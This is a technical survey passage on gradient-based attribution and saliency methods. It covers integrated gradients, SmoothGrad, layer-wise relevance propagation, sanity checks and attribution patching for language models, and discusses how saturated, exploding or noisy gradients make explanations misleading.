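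An example with a single input shows the core of the proof. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model outputs x/2. The output of another starts at 0, rises by 1 per unit until x = 1.5, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 2 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. The theorem applies whenever the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood around the input and the models are flexible enough to change slope between the two, as ReLU networks are.

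The plain gradient is better at predicting the effect of a small enough change. It would be 0.5 for the first model and −1 for the second. Under saturation, such as at x = 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient correctly predicts that a small change will have no effect, while integrated gradients correctly show that x raised the output from its baseline value. A high integrated gradient therefore does not predict how the output will respond to a further change in x.

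The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and examined 20 examples. They used each method to infer which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. They mostly considered changes of up to 10 percent of the feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing for single pixels in images. The researchers recommended answering these questions directly by changing the input and running the network again.

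Integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem is that a user can't infer local behaviour from the result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising for simple scores to miss the behaviour of a complicated model. Its own theorems show that attributions can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and it proposes scoring groups of inputs together.

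Researchers can still use attributions to decide what to check. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. Because of this, the researchers inspected the architecture and found a design fault that kept the network from fully combining the information about atoms and bonds.

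### Comparisons in 2026

There is still no agreed way to choose among these methods. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method depends on assumptions, and they provide a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline and path.

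Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared several path methods and SmoothGrad on eleven image classifiers. Their new method, ERIG, divides the change in output at each step of the path among the pixels, with weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. An earlier method, IDGI, uses weights proportional to gᵢ² itself. The results for ResNet-101 show how much the ranking depends on the measure.

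| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Largest change in the map (lower is better) | Relative change in the map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.07 |

IDGI had the best insertion score but the worst overlap with the object. SmoothGrad had the worst insertion score and the second-best overlap. Standard integrated gradients scored best on this network in another fidelity test, which tracks accuracy as the image regains detail.

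The last two columns measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. ERIG appears about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients in the first, but only 28 times as stable in the second, which divides the change by the size of the map. Much of the 8,000-fold difference may reflect smaller scores, since ERIG spreads the change in output over many pixels. A completely uniform map would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Myana and colleagues caution that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

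ERIG's formula also gives credit to inputs that don't affect the output, because exp(0) is 1. If the output equals x₁ and a second input has no effect, then with the recommended τ of 3 the second input gets 42 percent of the credit, whereas integrated gradients would give it zero.

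## What do exploding, noisy and fading gradients do to saliency maps?

Saliency maps can mislead when gradients are large, as well as when saturation hides inputs that matter. Maps of photographs are often full of speckle, and maps of sequences tend to give more weight to the last few steps. Some rules meant to clean up the maps can produce enormous scores, while others produce almost the same map for every class. One of these faults is the vanishing gradient, and several others come from multiplying many matrices together, which also causes many training problems.

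### Speckle in maps of photographs

In a typical saliency map of a photograph, bright pixels appear all over the object and the background. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that much of this speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. The function

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

behaves this way. Its output never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its derivative, 1 + cos(1000x), swings between 0 and 2.

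SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ), for k = 1 to n.

M(x + gₖ) is the ordinary map for one noisy copy, and gₖ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The recommended σ is 10 to 20 percent of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values, and using more than about 50 copies improves the map little. In the example above, with σ = 0.005, the average of 50 derivatives is typically within about 0.1 of the underlying slope of 1. Halving that error would take 200 copies.

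Fluctuating derivatives resemble the shattered gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues found in untrained networks, but *SmoothGrad* cites no research on vanishing or exploding gradients. It relates its method to training by citing a 1995 paper by Bishop on adding noise to the training data.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that people had built successive methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had properly tested. They proposed instead that the noise arises because a network does not filter out background features on the forward pass. These features activate ReLUs, and the gradient then flows back through those ReLUs to pixels that have little to do with the decision.

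Researchers tested whether a map can highlight useless pixels by pasting the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels into the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. The patch carries no information about the class because it never varies, and the trained network's test accuracy hardly changed. The saliency maps still had clearly non-zero gradients inside the patch. The maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did too, which suggests that fluctuation is not the whole explanation. Only DeepLIFT and the researchers' own method left the patch nearly blank.

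The gradients in the patch may have been correct. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, and nothing in training made the network insensitive to changes in that corner, so changing a patch pixel may well have changed the score.

Kim and colleagues then erased activations inside the network for 100 images. Erasing object activations reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class more than erasing background activations did. Yet the feature maps seemed to keep both kinds about equally often. The researchers judged this by eye and left counting the activations to later work.

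They also looked at the gradients in the intermediate layers of Inception v4. Background gradients that were small near the output became prominent near the input, which they attributed to noise growing exponentially through repeated multiplication. This is very close to the explanation of exploding gradients, but they cite no research on why deep networks are hard to train.

Their remedy, RectGrad, lets the gradient through a ReLU only if the unit's activation times the returning gradient exceeds a threshold. In most of the experiments, only the top 2 percent of units in each layer passed. They tested it by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in CIFAR-10, retraining the network and measuring its accuracy, where lower is better. The average accuracy across different amounts of replacement was 0.5385 for RectGrad, 0.5536 for SmoothGrad and 0.5568 for the plain saliency map. Choosing pixels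 at random gave 0.5562, so by this measure the plain map was no better than chance and RectGrad's advantage was small. RectGrad did much better in the reverse test, which replaced the lowest-scoring pixels.

### Maps that forget the start of a sequence

The clearest case of a training problem returning as a problem of interpretation comes from recurrent networks. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the saliency of the input at step t as

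|∂S/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} × … × ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) × ∂h_t/∂x_t|,

where S is the class score, h is the network's hidden state and T is the last step. The product in the middle is the one that Hochreiter had studied, and they cite Hochreiter's own 1998 account of the vanishing gradient.

The LSTM was meant to solve this problem with a memory that kept its value from step to step. Later versions added a forget gate, which multiplies the memory by a number between 0 and 1 at every step. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 61 percent of the gradient along the memory remains after 50 steps, compared with only 0.5 percent at 0.9. Ismail and colleagues' simplified formula also includes the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. The formula exaggerates the decay, because these two factors apply only once, at the end, along the direct route through the memory.

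They tested the effect on artificial sequences with 100 steps and 100 features per step. The sequences were random noise, except for a block of values that was 1 higher in one class and 1 lower in the other. They compared an ordinary LSTM with their own design, input-cell attention, which feeds the LSTM a learned weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at each step, instead of only the current one. This gives the gradient a short path from the last step back to every input.

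| Position of the block | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: map overlap | Input-cell attention: accuracy | Input-cell attention: map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

With the early block, the LSTM did little better than guessing. It had not learned to use the early steps, so a map that leaves them dark is accurate, and the failure is the known problem with training. With the middle block, the LSTM classified almost every sequence correctly, so it must have used those steps, but the map failed to show this, and the overlap was still 0.000.

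The overlap score compares the saliency values with the inputs in both size and position. A faint map in the right place can therefore score close to 0, and even a good map scores far below 1 because the noise inputs count too.

In a more realistic test, the network had to recognize which task a person was performing from a series of brain scans that ended with a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so those scans were useless for the task. Yet more than 70 percent of the LSTM's most salient features came from them. Removing the top 10 percent of features according to the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by 2 percent. Removing the features chosen by the network with input-cell attention lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6 percent, so the LSTM had evidently relied on information missing from its own map.

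The attention needs to cover the whole sequence. When Ismail and colleagues applied it only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer but still faded. This remedy also requires training a different network, so it cannot fix the saliency maps of an LSTM already in use.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the architecture and changed the training. For each example, the program computes the input gradient, replaces the inputs that have the lowest gradients with random values, and runs the network again. The loss becomes

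classification loss + λ × (difference between the two sets of output probabilities),

with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of difference. The network thus learns to give the same answer without the inputs it supposedly ignores. A λ of 1 worked in all their experiments, but training was slow. On CIFAR-10, it took about 124 passes of 75 seconds each, compared with 118 passes of 24 seconds for ordinary training, and it needed twice the memory.

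The new training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps on three artificial datasets with early, middle and late blocks. On a broader benchmark of ten datasets, however, the LSTM's gradient maps were less precise than random scores, by 0.113 with ordinary training and 0.119 with the new training, so the late bias was not their only problem. For an LSTM with input-cell attention, the new training raised precision from 0.060 above random to 0.118 above.

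### Relevance scores that blow up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can produce very large scores in a single layer, without multiplying terms across many layers, because it divides by each unit's total input. Suppose a sigmoid unit has a relevance of 1, and two lower units contribute 10 and −9.99 to its total input of 0.01. Their scores are 10/0.01 = 1,000 and −9.99/0.01 = −999. These add up to 1, so they satisfy the conservation rule in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which requires a unit to pass on exactly the relevance it received.

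The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. With the same two contributions, it gives the following scores.

| ε | Score for the contribution of 10 | Score for the contribution of −9.99 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −999 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | −90.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 9.90 | −9.89 | 0.01 |

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) points out that the rule breaks conservation. In this example, an ε of 0.1 absorbs 91 percent of the relevance. A unit with a larger total input loses much less. With contributions of 3 and 1, the same ε absorbs 2.4 percent.

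The example uses a sigmoid because it outputs about 0.5 even when its total input is close to zero, so it can receive a lot of relevance that is then divided by a number close to zero. Plain ReLU networks are safer because, under the basic rule, the relevance of a ReLU is proportional to its activation. A unit with a total input of 0.01 therefore normally receives very little relevance, and the two small numbers cancel in the division. The result is gradient times input, which explodes only if the gradient does. Relevance can still explode if the program leaves the bias out of the denominator, because the bias can give the unit a large activation while the other contributions add up to almost zero.

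ε has no standard value. For LSTMs that classified the sentiment of sentences, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports that 0.001 was enough for most versions of LRP, but one version needed 0.2, the smallest tested value that kept it stable. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 in every layer and notes that this smooths the scores by damping units with small total inputs. According to *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022), all the scores shrink towards zero if ε is too large.

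In very deep networks, scores can blow up even with the epsilon rule, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. The alpha-beta rule is a more thorough remedy because it never lets positive and negative contributions cancel in the denominator. It multiplies each unit's share of the positive contributions by α and its share of the negative contributions by −β, with α − β = 1. For the contributions 10 and −9.99, the usual choice of α = 2 and β = 1 gives scores of 2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores are 1 and 0, and relevance can't grow as it is passed back toward the input. *ECQx* (2021) uses the alpha-beta rule for convolutional layers partly because it reduces gradient shattering, a concept from research on training.

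### Why cleaner maps can look the same for every class

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, also removes negative signals. At each ReLU, it applies both the gradient's rule and the deconvnet's. If a is the unit's activation on the forward pass and R the returning signal,

signal passed on = R if a > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Guided backpropagation produces much crisper maps than plain gradients. But *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that it and many other modified backpropagation rules largely ignore the network's later layers, including the layer that chooses the class.

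The reason is easiest to see in the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. Each layer redistributes relevance through a matrix with no negative entries, and the map depends on the product of these matrices. For example, suppose a network has two units per layer. In every layer, the left unit passes 80 percent of its relevance to the left unit in the layer below and 20 percent to the right one. The right unit passes 40 percent to the left and 60 percent to the right. The shares that reach the left unit are listed below.

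| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the left unit | All relevance starts at the right unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.670 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If the left unit at the top stood for "cat" and the right one for "dog", their maps would be indistinguishable after ten layers, because the matrix product has approached a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. Changing the relevance at the top then only multiplies the map by a number, which software removes when it rescales the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices themselves converge to a limit that meets mild conditions.

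Because real networks have a limited number of layers, the researchers also measured the effect. They put two random lists of relevance into an upper layer, propagated both down, and computed the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Nearly all the modified rules they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 reached at least 0.99. With β = 0, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. They traced DeepLIFT's lack of convergence to a step in which positive and negative relevance can turn into each other. When they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that negative values prevent convergence.

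Their proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because setting negative signals to zero makes the backward pass nonlinear. For that method they relied on measurements and on an earlier analysis by Nie and colleagues, who concluded that it tends to reconstruct parts of the input image. RectGrad also failed, although Kim and colleagues had found its maps sensitive to the class when they compared images with slightly altered copies that the network misclassified.

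Saxe and colleagues had already described a milder form of this collapse, in which a few singular values come to dominate the product of many random Gaussian matrices. Negative entries slow this process, and the ordinary gradient still depended on the later layers in the trained networks that Sixt and colleagues examined.

Some users of LRP apply the basic rule in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. With this combination, the later layers of VGG-16 could brighten or dim whole regions of the saliency map, but the fine detail stayed the same. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

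### Randomization tests and the replies to them

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had questioned guided backpropagation with a simple test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

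Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Sixt and colleagues later found that a software bug had kept those maps identical in the tests of the early layers. Their corrected version still gave the same map after they randomized the last layer, so the main criticism holds.

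In absolute value, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input stayed similar to the originals after the weights in several groups of layers were randomized. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods give a black background pixel a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so the outline of a digit remains visible and a viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

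Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had biased the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, and it can match the trained network's map even if the method is sound. They built tasks in which the right answer was known and a random network would be unlikely to find it. In one task, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in an untrained network but mainly the relevant one in a trained network.

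This is a fair objection to the original choice of images, though the evidence is mostly example maps. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with one whose layers were all random, so the lower layers alone could have changed the maps. Their findings therefore do not contradict those of Sixt and colleagues.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further objections. First, the usual similarity score depends on how the maps from before and after randomization vary together. Unrelated noise does not, so a method that returned random dots would pass with an excellent score, and plain gradients gain an unfair advantage because they are shattered and noisy. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make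 it relevant. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry signals past a randomized layer, the logits before and after randomization remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also remain similar.

They also blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how the network's output fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Five of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP in 2015, but their mathematical point about noise holds regardless. The blurring test is less decisive because most ImageNet photographs show a single object, and a map that marks this object will do well even if it would be identical for every other class.

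Sixt and colleagues ran a test that avoids most of these difficulties. They left the weights unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The two maps had a similarity close to 1 for the rules that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. Noise may have lowered the other methods' scores, but it can't explain why the converging rules gave nearly the same map for two different classes.

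Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes the weights of a new image classifier from the deepest layers to the shallowest, and takes the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that the original maps reflect the image features the model uses. Maps of random dots would also have low similarity, so the result is convincing only alongside evidence that the highlighted regions affect the prediction.

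## How do attribution methods for language models handle saturated gradients?

A saliency map scores a network's inputs. Researchers who study language models often want to score the network's internal parts too, to find the few that produce a particular behaviour. The method that needs the least compute multiplies a gradient by a change in activation. It can miss an important part, just as a saliency map can miss an important pixel, because the gradient is nearly zero wherever the network's response has levelled off.

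A language model takes a series of tokens as input and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. In each attention head, every token has three other lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values. The other layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks with one hidden layer that process each token separately. Before a layer uses the residual stream, layer normalization usually subtracts the stream's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation.

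### Swapping activations between two runs

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail and copy a single activation from one run into the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The second prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right continuation is "John".

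The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the first, and lets the run continue. The researcher then measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If this difference rises to its value in the first run, the replaced activation carried enough information to change the answer. When Nanda copied the residual stream one layer and one token at a time, the decisive information was at the name just before "gave" in the early layers and moved to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

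Every copied activation needs its own forward pass, which becomes impractical in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B. Nanda's shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect on the measure M from its gradient:

change in M ≈ Σ (a_new − a_old) × ∂M/∂a.

The sum runs over the numbers in the activation, and the gradient comes from the run that receives the copy. Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this makes testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster.

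If the new value is zero and M is the error, this approximation is the same estimate that Mozer and Smolensky used in 1989 to decide which units to delete. Kramár and colleagues credit it to Nanda and to pruning papers from 2016 and 2017, so pruning research contributed to this method, as it had to the brain maps of 1995.

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to find candidates that researchers should then check with activation patching. Its estimates were fairly accurate for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but poor for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

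### When attention is nearly all on one token

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, A and B. The softmax weight on A is then the sigmoid of A's score minus B's score. Kramár and colleagues note that the weight also follows a sigmoid when there are many tokens but only one key changes. The table compares the true change in A's weight with the linear estimate, which is the slope at the starting point times the change in the difference in scores.

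| Gap before | Gap after | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.231 | +0.250 |
| 0 | 8 | +0.4997 | +2.0 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.4997 | −0.0027 |
| 8 | −8 | −0.9993 | −0.0054 |

The estimate is good for the small change in the first row. In the second row, it is four times too large and also impossible, because no weight can exceed 1. In the last two rows, the head starts with 99.97 percent of its attention on A, and the estimate is 186 times too small.

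Underestimates do more harm than overestimates because researchers check the parts in order of estimated effect. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an underestimate can put an important part so low on the list that researchers never check it. Whether a saturated head causes an overestimate or an underestimate depends on which run receives the copied activations. Kramár and colleagues copy activations from a reference prompt into the run that shows the behaviour. If a head attends almost entirely to one token in that run, the estimated effect of its queries and keys can be near zero even if they matter.

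Plotting each part's true rank against its estimated rank in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, revealed parts whose effects had been underestimated. One prompt gave Barcelona as a city and Spain as its country, and the other used Beijing and China. Many of the worst underestimates were for queries and keys that greatly changed the attention weights when patched. This is good evidence that saturated attention is a practical problem in trained models, though it comes from one pair of prompts.

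Kramár and colleagues seem to have come across the problem independently. They cite the pruning papers but not the papers on DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which had analyzed the same failure in 2017. They also do not cite the work of Hochreiter or of Glorot and Bengio.

### Recomputing the softmax

The main correction in AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, is to compute the softmax instead of approximating it. For a changed query, the program combines the new query with the old keys and works out the attention weights that would result. It then uses a gradient only for what happens afterwards:

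change in M ≈ Σ (new weight − old weight) × ∂M/∂weight.

For the head whose gap falls from 8 to 0, the formula uses the true change of −0.4997 instead of −0.0027. The formula handles changed keys the same way. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The estimate can still be wrong if a later layer is saturated.

For MLP neurons, Kramár and colleagues copied the value after the activation function rather than before it. This leaves the activation function out of the estimate, so the remaining function is closer to linear.

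They also found misses that were not caused by a flat curve. A part of a model can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose a part has a direct effect of 10 and an effect of −9 through one later layer, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation gives −10 for the indirect effect, an error of only 11 percent, the estimated total is 0.

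The second correction, GradDrop, makes one backward pass for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer to zero each time. It adds up the sizes of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 10, and blocking any other layer leaves 0, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. The score is this close to the true effect only by coincidence, but it is large enough for the part to be checked.

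Kramár and colleagues examined the three MLP neurons with the worst underestimates that GradDrop had corrected on the city prompt. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. These high ratios fit the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

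"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compares methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes each needs to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including methods that patch components in groups. For attention on the city prompt, most of the further improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped on single pairs of prompts but less on averages over many pairs, because the effects seldom cancel in the same way for every prompt. For such averages, the paper recommends recomputing the softmax for attention and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

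Either correction can still miss important parts of the model, so Kramár and colleagues added a check that patches random groups of low-scoring parts and puts a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Other researchers want to know which connections matter as well as which parts. A circuit is a small set of connections that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the model. Even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLPs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this simple method did better than existing methods, which relied on real patching.

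Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, recognized EAP as an old method in a new place. They pointed out that its formula is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, as Shrikumar and colleagues had described it, and that Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown how it fails when the gradient is zero. They also took their remedy, EAP-IG, from integrated gradients. It mixes the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the input) of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over the mixtures:

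score = (z′ − z) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L/∂v, with the gradient taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1 to m.

Here z and z′ are the sender's outputs on the original and altered prompts, e and e′ are the embeddings of those prompts, v is the receiver's input, and L is the loss.

They used only five steps. In the two-token example, if the gap moves evenly from 0 in the altered prompt to 8 in the original, the true change in the attention weight is 0.50. The estimate is 0.0027 with the single gradient, 0.30 with five steps and 0.48 with fifty, so even five steps remove most of the error. But the scores do not have the completeness of integrated gradients, because the formula uses only the endpoints of the sender's output, which can follow a curved path when the embeddings move in a straight line.

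The average also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a loss that plain EAP cannot handle. Researchers often use this divergence to measure how far patching moves the model's predicted probabilities. On the unpatched run it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every connection. Mozer and Smolensky had the same problem with the squared error of a well-trained network.

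Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They kept the highest-ranked connections as the circuit, replaced the activations on all the others with those from the altered prompts, and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remained. A score of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model.

| Task | EAP compared with EAP-IG |
|---|---|
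| Who receives the object | Both level off at about 0.6, while real patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gendered pronouns for professions | Both exceed 0.8, with real patching ahead in small circuits |
| A later year than the one given | EAP-IG is ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG is ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Agreement of subject and verb | EAP fails completely until the circuit has 1,000 connections |
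| Category of an object | At 2,000 connections, EAP is about halfway and EAP-IG with the divergence is fully faithful |

EAP gave too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which is necessary for the subject–verb agreement task. Many of the heads it selected had no input from the rest of the circuit, so the program removed them, which left the circuits of 100 and 200 connections empty.

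The experiments show that averaging helps, but they are weaker evidence that saturation was the reason. EAP-IG's scores always correlated better than EAP's with the scores from real patching, at above 0.8, but its errors were not consistently smaller. Across all the connections, EAP-IG's ranking was further than EAP's from the ranking by real patching. It did better only among roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a circuit. Counting the important connections with near-zero gradients would have tested the saturation explanation more directly.

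*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing facts stored in language models, treats it as settled that plain gradients saturate and produce circuits with key parts missing, so it uses EAP-IG instead.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers, aiming for input scores that add up to the output. It reports that gradient times input violates this requirement especially badly at layer normalization.

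A list of two numbers shows why. For 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization returns 1 and −1. For 5 and 1 it also returns 1 and −1. The larger number always becomes 1, so both gradients are zero, even though swapping the numbers would reverse the output. In longer lists the separate gradients need not be zero, but the sum of gradient times input still nearly vanishes, because doubling the whole list hardly changes the result. Ali and colleagues calculated that the share of relevance that survives is

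ε / (ε + variance),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an ε of 0.000001 and a variance of 1, about a millionth is left.

Their remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. For inputs of 3 and 1, the gradients of the first output become 0.5 and −0.5, which give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 that add up to the output of 1. The change adds one command to the code and does not make the scores slower to compute. Nanda suggested the same fix for patching the residual stream.

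Ali and colleagues also fixed the attention weights, so that each head adds up its values in constant proportions. They tested the scores by starting from a blank text and restoring the highest-scoring words first. If the scores are good, the model's confidence should rise quickly. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area under the confidence curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with fixed attention, 0.907 with fixed normalization and 0.908 with both. Most of the gain came from fixing normalization, and fixing attention alone slightly lowered the result on two of the nine datasets.

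Although these researchers knew the earlier work well, they describe the fault as a failure of scores to add up, not as saturation. They cite both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and one of them, Müller, also co-wrote the 2010 paper that explained single predictions with gradients.

Fixed attention weights give no relevance to the queries and keys, so the scores cannot explain why a head attended to a token. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow back through the softmax. When a head multiplies attention weights by values, their rule gives half of the relevance to each. The part that reaches the weights then passes to the scores by a linear approximation at the actual scores:

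relevance of score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ),

where xᵢ is the score, sᵢ the attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight.

This rule doesn't remove saturation. With attention scores of 8 and 0, and a relevance of 1 on the first attention weight, the first score receives a relevance of 8 × (1 − 0.99966), or 0.0027. This is the same size as the poor linear estimate in the earlier table, and a constant term absorbs the remaining relevance. Saturation doesn't affect the half of the relevance that passes through the values, so the input tokens still get sensible relevance scores, but the queries and keys get very little.

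Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on three large models. For Llama 2, they replaced tokens in order of relevance, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For the other two, they counted how often the highest-scoring token lay in the passage marked as the answer to a question.

| Method | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
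|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The paper attributes the poor results of gradient methods mainly to noise and cites Balduzzi and colleagues on shattered gradients, applying research on training to attribution for language models. The results for Llama 2 suggest that noise is only part of the problem. Averaging gradients at points near the input, as SmoothGrad does, made the scores worse than random, while averaging them along a path from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does, improved the scores greatly. On Flan-T5, however, integrated gradients did far worse than a single gradient.

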